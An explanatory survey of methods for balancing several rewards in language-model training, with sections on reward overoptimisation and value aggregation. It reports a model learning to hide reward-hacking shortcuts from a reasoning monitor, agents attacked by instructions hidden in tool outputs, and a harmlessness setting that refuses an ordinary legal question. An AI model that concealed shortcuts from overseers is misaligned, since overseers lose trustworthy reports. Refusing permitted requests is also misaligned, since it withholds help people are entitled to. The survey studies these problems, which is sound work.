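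GDPO normalises each reward separately and adds the results, so in the last row each reward contributes 0.71. It then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so they don't grow as the developer adds rewards.

Separate normalisation can't help when two rewards are exactly opposed, so someone still has to decide which reward matters more. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that earn (1,1,0) on one reward and (0,0,1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no training signal. They say GDPO gives one, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel exactly.

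A simpler remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. The advantages are then ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1, and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model this way to avoid a bias related to question difficulty. In their own test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way used the required output format 0% of the time, compared with 76% under GRPO and 81% under GDPO.

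### GDPO's results

That test involved calling software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. For a model twice the size, accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO.

A second test used competition mathematics and gave one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest.

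| Model | Accuracy before | With GRPO | With GDPO | Too long before | With GRPO | With GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both scores for all three models, but it left all three less accurate than they were before training. Shorter answers are somewhat less accurate on problems this hard. GDPO's advantage over GRPO is more dependable for brevity than for accuracy. Across three models and five sets of problems, it broke the length limit less often in all 15 comparisons and was more accurate in 10.

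The length reward was much easier to earn than the accuracy reward. Both methods reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while accuracy fell. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Answers became clearly longer only at a weight of 0.25.

Changing the reward itself worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct. With this rule, GDPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above its starting point, and only 12.3% of answers were too long. GRPO with the same rule reached 53.3%, with 29.2% of answers too long. The rule resembles a strict priority for correctness over brevity, but it applies to each answer separately and needs no carefully chosen weight.

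Adding a third reward, for code that runs without errors, gave similar results. On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, GDPO and GRPO both passed 65.6% of test cases. GDPO's programs crashed or failed to compile less often (2.5% against 3.9%), and fewer of its answers were too long (15.8% against 19.3%).

### A different diagnosis

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, see a different problem in the same formula. For two rewards with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, GRPO divides by

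√(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The divisor is larger when the rewards rise and fall together and smaller when they conflict. Hu and colleagues consider this useful because it adjusts the strength of training to the relationship between the rewards. But the adjustment is slight when one reward has a much larger scale than the other. If σ₁ is 1 and σ₂ is 10, moving the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 changes the divisor only from 9.5 to 10.5. CorrGRPO replaces each σ in the divisor with 1, so the same change in correlation moves the divisor from 1 to 1.7. It leaves the numerator unchanged, so the developer's weights on the rewards still affect training.

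CorrGRPO doesn't repair the loss of information that GDPO addresses. When the totals are 0 and 2, both rewards vary together, and CorrGRPO divides ±1 by 2 to get advantages of ±0.5. When the totals are 0 and 1, only one reward varies, and CorrGRPO divides ±0.5 by 1, which gives the same advantages. CorrGRPO in effect counts two rewards that agree as one piece of evidence, while GDPO counts them as two. CorrGRPO's treatment makes sense for overlapping checks, such as whether a program compiles and whether it runs, but GDPO's makes more sense for separate values that happen to agree on a particular answer.

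Hu and colleagues prove that, for any one prompt, CorrGRPO pushes the model in the same direction as GRPO and changes only the strength of the push. The method therefore works by changing how much each prompt contributes to training. One risk is that if two rewards of different sizes move in exactly opposite directions, the divisor falls almost to zero and the advantages become enormous.

Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards: correct formatting, valid syntax, successful compilation, running without errors, passing every test, similarity to a reference solution, and speed. The table gives the average share of problems solved across four benchmarks.

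| Parameters | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO performed best at every model size. GDPO was clearly ahead of GRPO only at the largest size, so its advantage seems to depend on the task and the rewards. The biggest difference was on the 228 test problems from the same collection as the training data, where the largest model solved about 55 with CorrGRPO, 37 with GDPO and 36 with GRPO. However, fewer of that model's programs ran without errors with CorrGRPO (81%) than with GRPO (86%).

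The seven rewards are mostly steps towards one goal, so they are a weak test of how the methods handle conflicting values. Another experiment by Hu and colleagues tests this more directly. They trained agents that use software tools, with one reward for finishing the user's task and one for resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. An agent can earn the second reward by refusing to do much. On a benchmark called Agent Security Bench, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 65% of ordinary tasks before training, 30% after GRPO and 60% after CorrGRPO. In a separate set of attacks, 36% succeeded before training, 14% after GRPO and 6% after CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO's advantage varied between models. On a combined measure of usefulness and security, it led GRPO by 16 percentage points for this model and by about one point for a newer 8-billion-parameter model. The agent experiment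 did not include GDPO.

### Looking for updates that help every value

An update under GRPO, GDPO or CorrGRPO can still improve one value at another's expense. Multiple-gradient descent avoids this, but computing a gradient for every value takes a lot of computation. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) propose PAMA, which compares advantages instead of gradients and adds one comparison per value, regardless of the model's size. It sets negative advantages to zero, then uses the smallest advantage across the values. For example, if the advantages are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the update uses 0.3. If the harmlessness advantage is −0.2 instead, there is no update.

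He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary model, one that no small step can improve on every value. The proof leaves out the averaging over answers, and with averaging PAMA can stop at a model that could still improve on every value. Suppose a model gives three answers with equal probability, and their advantages on two values are (2,−1), (−1,2) and (−1,−1). Shifting probability from the third answer to the first two would improve both averages. But each answer has a negative advantage on at least one value, so the rule, applied answer by answer, makes no change.

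In a test with eight repetitions, He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2, a small model with 125 million parameters, to write film reviews that were both positive and long. PAMA scored 2.32 for positivity and 1.42 for length, compared with 1.62 and 1.23 for a weighted sum. The result was different for LLaMA-2, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-gradient descent, approximated | −0.28 | 9.08 |
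| Weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |

He and Maghsudi describe this as success on both objectives, but PAMA had the lowest length score of the three models, and none of them dominates another. The experiment used a single random seed, and a reward for long answers is a poor stand-in for a human value.

### Averaging separately trained models

All of these methods settle the balance during training. With rewarded soups, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer can choose it afterwards. The developer copies one starting model for each value, trains each copy on its own reward, and then takes a weighted average of the copies, parameter by parameter. If a parameter is 0.20 in the helpful copy and 0.40 in the harmless one, a 75:25 mix sets it to 0.25. The developer can try another balance by changing the weights and averaging again, without retraining.

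Averaging two networks' parameters can easily produce a network that does nothing well. Averaging works when the two networks were trained from the same starting point and the networks on the straight line between them also perform well, a property called linear mode connectivity. Even then, a change that serves one value can undo a change that serves the other, which researchers call interference.

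Two papers from largely the same group at Hefei University of Technology propose ways to reduce interference. The earlier one, *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), introduces a method called MVA. It trains the copies one after another and penalizes changes to a new copy that are statistically dependent on the changes to earlier ones. It also drops the rule that the averaging weights must add up to 1, so the developer can add the full change for helpfulness and the full change for harmlessness to the starting model, instead of half of each. MVA builds many such mixtures, scores them on a small validation set and discards the dominated ones.

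The table shows how much each part contributed for LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, according to two reward models.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Neither part | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Free weights only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Independence penalty only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Most of the gain came from the penalty, but raising its strength from 1 to 50 hardly changed the results. The paper also gives a proof that changes merge better when they are more independent. However, the proof assumes that dependence between the changes lowers the reward, which is most of the conclusion, so the table is stronger evidence.

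The later method, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, starts from the training data. When people compare two answers for helpfulness, a harmlessness reward model often prefers the answer that they rejected. VC-Soup removes such comparisons before training. It measures how far the chosen answer beats the rejected one on each value, in standardised units. If the two gaps are *g*₁ and *g*₂, the consistency score is

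(*g*₁ + *g*₂) / √(2(*g*₁² + *g*₂²)).

A comparison with gaps of 2 and 1 scores 0.95, while one with gaps of 2 and −1 scores 0.32. A threshold of 0.7 keeps the first and drops the second. With two values, the chosen answer is better on both in almost every comparison that this threshold keeps.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Trained for helpfulness | 2.37 | −2.56 |
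| Trained for harmlessness | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Average of those two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Trained for helpfulness, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Trained for harmlessness, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| VC-Soup | 2.20 | 0.57 |

Plain averaging does better than choosing between the two specialised models at random. A random choice with an average helpfulness of 1.62 would have an average harmlessness of about −1.87, compared with −0.01 for the averaged model. Filtering the training data accounts for most of the remaining improvement. A single model trained for helpfulness on filtered data loses 0.28 points of helpfulness and gains 2.67 points of harmlessness, without any averaging.

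The two papers' explanations appear to conflict. MVA is designed to make the changes unrelated, and its heat maps show similarities closer to zero. VC-Soup produces changes that point in more similar directions, and the paper attributes its success to that. Both explanations could be right if only opposing changes cause harm, but then MVA's penalty also discourages similar changes that do no harm. Neither paper tests whether only opposing changes cause harm.

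VC-Soup has drawbacks too. Stricter filtering shortens the front, so a developer has fewer balances to choose from. It also removes comparisons in which the values disagree, such as those involving requests for dangerous information, so the model is trained on few examples of how people resolve these conflicts.

With honesty as a third value, VC-Soup had the best average score, 2.39. A plain weighted combination of the training losses averaged 1.42 but scored higher on harmlessness, 0.46 against VC-Soup's 0.11. The average depends heavily on the scale of the honesty scores, which ranged from −14.4 to 4.4 across the methods. Honesty accounts for 83% of VC-Soup's lead over the weighted combination.

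GPT-4, an older OpenAI model used as a judge, also rated VC-Soup's answers above those of every rival on each value tested. But it gave low marks to the weighted combination, which the reward models had scored as competitive. The ranking of the other methods therefore depends partly on which model does the scoring.

### Writing the balance into the prompt

Averaging keeps one model per value and never trains the mixtures. A third approach trains a single model to follow a stated balance between the values. Among earlier versions, Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt, which requires knowing the range of each reward, and Panacea stores each value's weight inside the network's layers. MO-ODPO writes the weights into the prompt as text.

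Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found that the best mix of value weights to train on depends on the values. Training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it drastically shrank the front for humour and helpfulness. Training more on extreme weights restored the front.

Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the choice as training goes on. A prompt might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by the user's question. Each round has three steps:

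1. Draw weights at random from the current distribution, and have the model answer eight prompts under them.
2. Find out which weights the answers served worst, and shift the distribution towards them.
3. Draw new weights from the shifted distribution, have the model answer 64 prompts, and train it on the weighted sum of the rewards.

Lee and colleagues call the part that shifts the distribution an adversary because it targets the model's weak points. It uses each reward's approximate rank within the batch, so a reward on a larger scale can't dominate. A low score can mean that the model needs more training on a balance, but it can also mean that the balance is hard to satisfy, in which case more training may achieve little.

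MAESTRO was compared with five alternatives on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using two values at a time and, in one case, three. The table gives training time on one A100 graphics processor when the two values were harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | Hours |
|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups, which averages models trained on uneven mixes of the values | at least 18.78 |
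| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 20.37 |
| One model for each of 11 balances | 101.94 |

A single ordinary run took about 9.3 hours, so the times in the table mostly depend on how many runs each method needs. For three values, rewarded soups would need three runs, or about 28 hours. MAESTRO would still need only one, though that run might have to be longer.

Over five seeds, MAESTRO had the largest hypervolume on all three pairs of values, though it was about level with Bone Soups on humour and helpfulness. It also matched or beat the 11 separate models, which is surprising because a model trained for a single balance should be at least as good at that balance. Either training on one balance helps with the others, or the separate models hadn't learned all they could.

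Most of the scoring used the same reward models that had guided training, so Lee and colleagues rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO still ranked first, but Rewards-in-Context fell sharply, which suggests that it had learned the quirks of its own reward models. The researchers also trained a model on one pair of values and then prompted it to balance a different pair. It covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide as the starting model did with the same prompts.

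The control changed how the model answered a question about which animals one can hunt for fun. At 100% helpful, the model listed several. At 50:50, it gave a list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. At 100% harmless, it declined to answer, even though the question is legal and ordinary in many places. The balance is set by text in the prompt, so if a company let users edit that text, they could turn harmlessness down to zero.

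According to the theory behind MAESTRO, a model that comes close to the best weighted sum for every balance of values is approximately Pareto-optimal wherever all the weights are positive. Nothing guarantees that such a model exists or that training will find it. Training also relies on weighted sums, which can miss points where the Pareto front curves inwards.

### Steering a finished model

SITAlign, a method from *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), influences what a model writes without retraining it. It maximises one reward while keeping the others above set thresholds. The approach is based on the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people often pursue one main goal and ask only that other things be good enough.

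A small experiment supports the idea. The researchers sampled 20 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them from −36 to 0 with a reward model, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or more to be harmless, so pushing the score much higher would bring little benefit.

For each new token, SITAlign takes the most likely candidates and has another model continue the answer from each one. It then scores the continuations on every value and sets a multiplier for each threshold. Finally, it picks a candidate with probability proportional to

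the original probability × e^(weighted sum of scores / β),

where the multipliers are the weights and β sets the size of the KL penalty.

Finding the exact multipliers at every token would be too slow, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation around zero, which can miss a strict threshold. Suppose two candidates are equally likely and β = 1. One scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the other has the opposite scores. If average harmlessness must be at least 0.5, such an approximation gives a multiplier of 1.18 and an average of 0.54, which meets the threshold. If the threshold is 0.99, it gives a multiplier of 3.67 and an average of only 0.94. The paper bounds the loss on a single quantity that combines the objective with the limits, which doesn't show that an answer meets each threshold.

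SITAlign beat the leading method for combining several rewards during writing by 22.3% in GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness, with helpfulness as the main reward and a threshold on harmlessness. With a threshold on humour, the lead was about 10%. However, the method is slow because a 200-token answer requires 4,000 continuations, given ten candidates per token, two values and one continuation for each pair of candidate and value.

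LARA, the method by Chittepu and colleagues, scores answers by reward minus a multiplier times cost. The developer chooses the multiplier in advance, using a small set of prompts and several sampled answers to each. Raising the multiplier never increases the average cost, so a binary search quickly finds the value that just meets the limit. In the simplest use, the model then writes several answers to each new prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

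Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability. The first has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the second has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. The average cost may be at most 0. With β = 1 and no multiplier, the best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time, for an average cost of 0.46. A multiplier of 0.5 gives both answers the same score, so the best policy gives each half the time and the average cost drops to 0.

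The theory covers a policy that chooses whole answers with exactly these probabilities. Picking the best of several samples only approximates that policy. With a multiplier of 0.4, the policy would give the first answer 55% of the time, but the best of 16 samples would almost always be the first answer. Chittepu and colleagues describe LARA's token-by-token steering as a heuristic without an exact guarantee. They also warn that the multiplier may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. They report that LARA improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. In their results, picking the best of several answers worked best and came close to methods that retrain the model.

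### Cost, control and guarantees

| Method | Training for two values | How to change the balance later | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO and CorrGRPO | One run per balance | Train again | None about the final trade-off |
| PAMA | One run | No setting for it | Pareto stationarity, by a simplified proof |
| MVA and VC-Soup | Two runs | Change the averaging weights | None that is firm |
| MAESTRO | One run | Edit the prompt | Near-optimal if one model can serve every balance |
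| SITAlign | None | Change the thresholds | A bound on the objective and limits combined |
| LARA | None, but it needs calibration | Find a new multiplier | Average cost, for the ideal policy over whole answers |

Steering takes extra compute for every answer, whereas training takes it only once, so steering suits a service with few users or with limits that change often. For a product with millions of users and a fixed balance between values, training on all the rewards together probably takes less compute overall. MAESTRO is the most attractive choice when users should have some control, provided the developer restricts the weights they can choose. No method in the table guarantees that every answer will be safe. Enforcing a firm limit on the average harmfulness score still requires a test on fresh data, as in HC-RLHF.

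The strongest evidence is for GDPO and CorrGRPO, because programs checked whether the answers were correct, the code ran or the attack succeeded. Those tests mostly covered technical goals such as accuracy and length. The experiments on helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and honesty used at most three values at a time and relied on reward models or GPT-4. None of the figures in this section comes from human raters, whereas people judged the answers in Safe RLHF.

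The models are also small, and some are old. The largest one these researchers trained has 8 billion parameters. PAMA, MVA, VC-Soup and MAESTRO all used LLaMA-2, which dates from 2023. MVA and VC-Soup started from a version with negative scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which left a lot of room for improvement. Today's leading models have already been trained extensively on both values, so the same methods might improve them much less.

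Companies have published some details of how they combine rewards. The chipmaker NVIDIA released GDPO, a method for normalising rewards, in January 2026 with code for three widely used training libraries. The GDPO paper also describes how DeepSeek normalised rewards for V3.2. The published details don't include which values either company combines in its products, or what weights it gives them.

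## Do the scores stand for the values?

Every method in the earlier sections starts from scores that somebody has already chosen. If a care service searches for a monitor with high privacy and safety scores, the results can't show that residents miss the neighbour who used to drop in, because no score measures that. Even a score that measures the right value may stop measuring it well once an algorithm optimizes the score strongly enough. And people who accept all the scores can still disagree about how to combine them.

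### Values that nobody scored

Suppose the service has ten units of staff effort to divide among privacy, safety and company (time spent talking with residents). Each value gains the square root of the effort spent on it, so the first unit does more good than the tenth. Residents care equally about all three, but the service scores only privacy and safety. An optimiser then moves effort to whatever raises those two scores.

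| Effort on privacy, safety and company | Scored total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6 | 2.83 | 5.28 |
| 3, 3, 4 | 3.46 | 5.46 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The first step helps residents, because the service was spending too little on privacy and safety. The later steps hurt residents, even though the total score keeps rising, and the optimiser stops only when staff have no time left to talk.

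Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. The attributes compete for resources, each has a lowest possible level, and the optimiser's score covers only some of them. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every unscored attribute is at its lowest level there. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could get a higher score by moving some of that attribute's resources to a scored one, so it would not have settled.

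The lowest level may be tolerable, but a second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no bound. This can happen, for example, if a rule sets a minimum effort on company and the square root is replaced with the natural logarithm, which falls without limit as effort approaches zero.

| Minimum effort on company | Scored total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 0.1 | 3.20 | 0.90 |
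| 0.001 | 3.22 | −3.69 |

An equal split would give a true total of 3.61. As the minimum falls, the scored total hardly rises, but the true total drops without limit.

The second theorem has two main conditions. The first is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the achievable states above any given level of utility must form a compact set.) The second is that the lowest level of some unscored attribute is low enough. The first condition fails if the values are perfect substitutes. For example, if each value equalled the effort spent on it, the true total would be 10 under every division, so neglecting company would not lower it.

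The model also assumes that the optimiser makes its score as high as possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper, lists the theorem among works on limiting optimisation power. The first table shows why such limits can help, because a search that stopped at the second row would have left residents better off than before.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best feed scores 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. An optimiser scored only on revenue and engagement quality raises both to 7.07 and leaves nothing for the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the authors' simulation, optimising any pair of attributes eventually left the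 person worse off than at the start.

### Holding still, or checking in

One remedy in the paper is to hold the unscored attributes fixed. If company stays at six units, the optimiser can only move effort between privacy and safety, so any gain in its score is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to prevent side effects on a large and unknown set of attributes.

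Another is for a person to check in regularly and change what the optimiser scores. When the division is 2, 2 and 6, extra effort does most for privacy and safety, so those are the right values to score until all three have about 3.33 units and would gain equally from more effort. The guarantee holds only if the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the world little between check-ins. If it can waste resources, the safest plan is to switch it off at once, because it might destroy a lot of company for a tiny gain in privacy.

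Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each check-in, the person scores only the attribute with the most to gain from extra effort and the one with the least, and holds the rest fixed. Suppose privacy, safety and company start at 2, 2 and 6. Scoring privacy and company gives 4, 2 and 4. Scoring privacy and safety next gives 3, 3 and 4, and further rounds approach an equal split.

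Both interactive remedies require the person to know how much each attribute matters at the moment, including the unscored ones. They suit values that people can recognise but can't easily turn into a formula. They can't protect a value nobody has noticed, and neither can a limit, because its multiplier is adjusted using a score.

### Scores that fail under pressure

Even when somebody has thought of a value, a reward model scores it only imperfectly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the effects of training a language model too hard against a reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its labels. Optimising the second model's score too far could lower the gold-standard score.

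Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, extended the question to combined rewards. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real reply, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged the results without human ratings, using an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety, so a "worse" answer here is one with a lower average.

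Training on either reward alone raised the judged quality up to a turning point, which the researchers call a proxy point, and then lowered it. When they fitted a surface to the results for both rewards, it peaked at a different pair of reward values from the two proxy points. They attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards.

An invented example shows how correlation can move the peak. Let the two rewards be *x* and *y*, and let true quality be

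20 − (*x* − 5)² − (*y* − 5)²,

which is highest at (5,5). Suppose that training on *x* alone also raises *y* by half as much, so that *y* = *x*/2. Quality along that path peaks at *x* = 6, because the rise in *y* is still helping after *x* has passed its best value. Training on *y* alone peaks at *y* = 6 for the same reason. A developer who combined the two findings would aim for (6,6), where quality is 18 instead of 20.

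Moskovitz and colleagues then used the joint peak to set limits. Their best version kept the language model as close as possible to the original, measured by KL divergence, while requiring each reward to equal its target. Its multipliers can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down after it overshoots. A version that required each reward to be at least its target did almost as well. Both beat ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten runs to find good weights for that method, as many as they used to find the targets.

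Limiting the rewards was not enough by itself. A version that maximised the rewards while keeping each below its target did worse than the other two versions. The researchers attributed this to unstable training. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low also reduced quality, and setting them jointly worked better than setting them separately.

The method needs some access to the true measure of quality to set its targets. A variant searches for the targets during a single training run, which saves a lot of computation, but in one run it settled on a local peak. The experiments covered only two rewards and one small model. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that their method guarantees convergence only for the average over training. Li and colleagues later addressed this gap with optimistic updates.

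Another approach is to train several reward models for the same value and optimise cautiously, for instance by using the lowest of their scores. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with noise added to a quarter of the training labels. This cautious approach practically eliminated over-optimisation when the system picked the best of several answers. With reinforcement learning, a small KL penalty was also needed. An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes, but if every annotator overlooked the same harm, all the reward models would probably fail to penalise it.

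The problem persists despite these remedies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats over-optimisation as a central concern and advises developers to check a finished system against new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests, however high its reward.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text for signs of reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by a shortcut, such as passing a coding test without solving the problem. Developers may be tempted to use those signs as a score and penalise them in training.

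Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows what can go wrong in its analysis of a small training run, separate from any production model, that applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

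The 61% is therefore a fall in talk about shortcuts. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have seen a great improvement, but the number of shortcuts seems to have gone up. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to that number, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80.

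In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training signal, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from a single small run. Google says it avoids training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. A model is less likely to learn to defeat a measure that developers read but don't train on, although developers then give up a direct way of correcting what they find.

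### Learning scores and priorities from choices

Instead of writing the scores by hand, researchers can try to infer them from people's choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start with a list of values and learn how well each action serves each value and how much weight each agent gives to each value. Their method uses both comparisons between courses of action and demonstrations of an agent's behavior.

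A person's choices between monitors narrow the range of weights they could be using. Someone who compares monitors by a weighted sum and prefers A (9,1) to C (1,9) must give privacy a weight above 0.5. If they also prefer A to the camera that scores (6,6), the weight must be above 0.625. But both choices fit a weight of 0.7 as well as one of 0.95. Inferring rewards from behaviour is generally difficult for this reason, since many rewards can explain the same choices.

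The researchers test their method in two simulations. One is a firefighting scenario, where the harder task is learning what the values mean in practice. The other is route choice on a network inspired by Shanghai's roads, where the values are correlated, so it is harder to identify how much weight an agent gives each one. For example, if the quickest road is also the cheapest, we can't tell from a driver's choice of that road whether they care more about time or money.

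*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a whole population. Each person compares pairs of behaviours once for every value and once overall. From these comparisons, the algorithm learns one shared set of value scores, sorts people into groups with similar priorities, and finds a set of weights and a policy for each group.

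They judge a grouping by two measures. Representativeness is the average share of a person's comparisons that the group's weights reproduce. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, and a low figure suggests that one of the groups is unnecessary. Suppose half of the residents give privacy a weight of 0.7 and half give it 0.3. The four monitors make six pairs. The two halves disagree about the three pairs among A, B and C, and agree about the three that include D. Putting each half in its own group would give a representativeness of 1 and a conciseness of 0.5. Putting everyone in one group with a privacy weight of 0.7 would lower representativeness to 0.75.

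Both papers rely on simulations, so they leave open how well the methods would recover the values of real people. They also depend on three assumptions:

- **A complete list of values.** Somebody supplies the list, so a value missing from it gets no score, and the theorem about omitted values still applies.
- **Agreement about meaning.** The paper on societies assumes a near-consensus about what each value means and gives medicine as an example. The two definitions of privacy in van de Poel's health app, secrecy and control, show how that can fail.
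- **Weighted sums.** Both papers assume that people combine values by weighting and adding them.

The third assumption rules out some sensible preferences. Someone who dislikes extremes might choose monitor B over A and also over C, although no weights rank B above both. An algorithm that allows only weighted sums has to treat one of these choices as an error.

### Values without an exchange rate

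A weighted sum also needs an exchange rate between values. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both. People can often still compare options that involve such values. Most would choose a monitor that was much safer and very slightly less private, though they couldn't say how many units of privacy a unit of safety is worth.

Closer cases are harder. Suppose two monitors score (7,4) and (4,7), both meet every limit, and the service decides after careful thought that neither is better. They still might not be equally good. If they were, improving the first to (7.2,4) would make it better than the second, but the service might reasonably still say that neither is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses the term "parity" for the relation between two options when neither is better and they aren't equal.

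If options are equally good, tossing a coin is fine. When they are on a par, Chang argues, the ordinary reasons don't settle the choice, and people can create a new reason by committing themselves to one option. The service might commit to being an organisation that protects privacy, which would give it a reason to pick (7,4). Such a commitment counts only after the ordinary reasons have failed, so it can't justify a monitor that breaks a limit or one that another monitor dominates.

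Standing by a commitment also keeps a service from drifting to a worse monitor. Without a commitment, it could swap (7,4) for (4,7) this year, and (4,7) for (6.8,4) next year. It might judge each new monitor no worse than the last, yet the first monitor dominates the third.

Parity gives a designer a reason to have the search return several designs instead of one. A weighted sum hides parity because almost any choice of weights puts one option ahead. With equal weights, (7,4) and (4,7) tie, but a gain of 0.2 on privacy for one of them puts it ahead. Parity can also arise earlier, when an engineer chooses between two acceptable ways of turning a value into a requirement.

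Not all philosophers accept parity. Some think one option is always better than, worse than or equal to the other, even if people sometimes can't tell which. Others think "better" is vague in such cases. The dispute matters in practice because a trial of both monitors might settle the question if the service merely lacks information, but more study won't help if the options are on a par. The two situations can feel much the same to the service, so if it declares parity too early, it may skip a trial that would have shown which monitor is better.

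### Arrow's theorem in design

If there is no exchange rate, a designer might use only the order in which each value ranks the designs. Here are three monitors and three values:

| Value | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | J | K | L |
| Safety | K | L | J |
| Ease of use | L | J | K |

J does better than K on two of the three values, K does better than L on two, and L does better than J on two. Majority rule therefore produces a cycle rather than a best monitor.

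Awarding points for rank avoids the circle, but how two designs compare can then depend on a third. If only privacy and safety count, and first place earns two points, second place one and third place none, K beats J by three points to two. If L goes off the market, first place earns one point and second place none, so J and K tie at one point each, even though neither has changed.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that such problems are unavoidable. He was writing about voters, but the theorem has the same form with values in their place. With at least three designs and two or more values, no method of combining rankings into a single consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions:

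1. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. If every value ranks one design above another, so does the overall ranking.
3. The overall order of two designs depends only on how the values rank those two.
4. No single value decides every comparison on which it has a preference.

Majority rule fails because it doesn't always give a consistent ranking, points fail the third condition, and strict priority fails the fourth.

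The philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that the theorem applies to engineering design, where one designer weighs several criteria. If he is right, no general procedure that combines criteria using only rankings can be fully satisfactory. The theorem doesn't rule out a good decision in a particular case. For instance, when one design dominates all the others, every reasonable method selects it.

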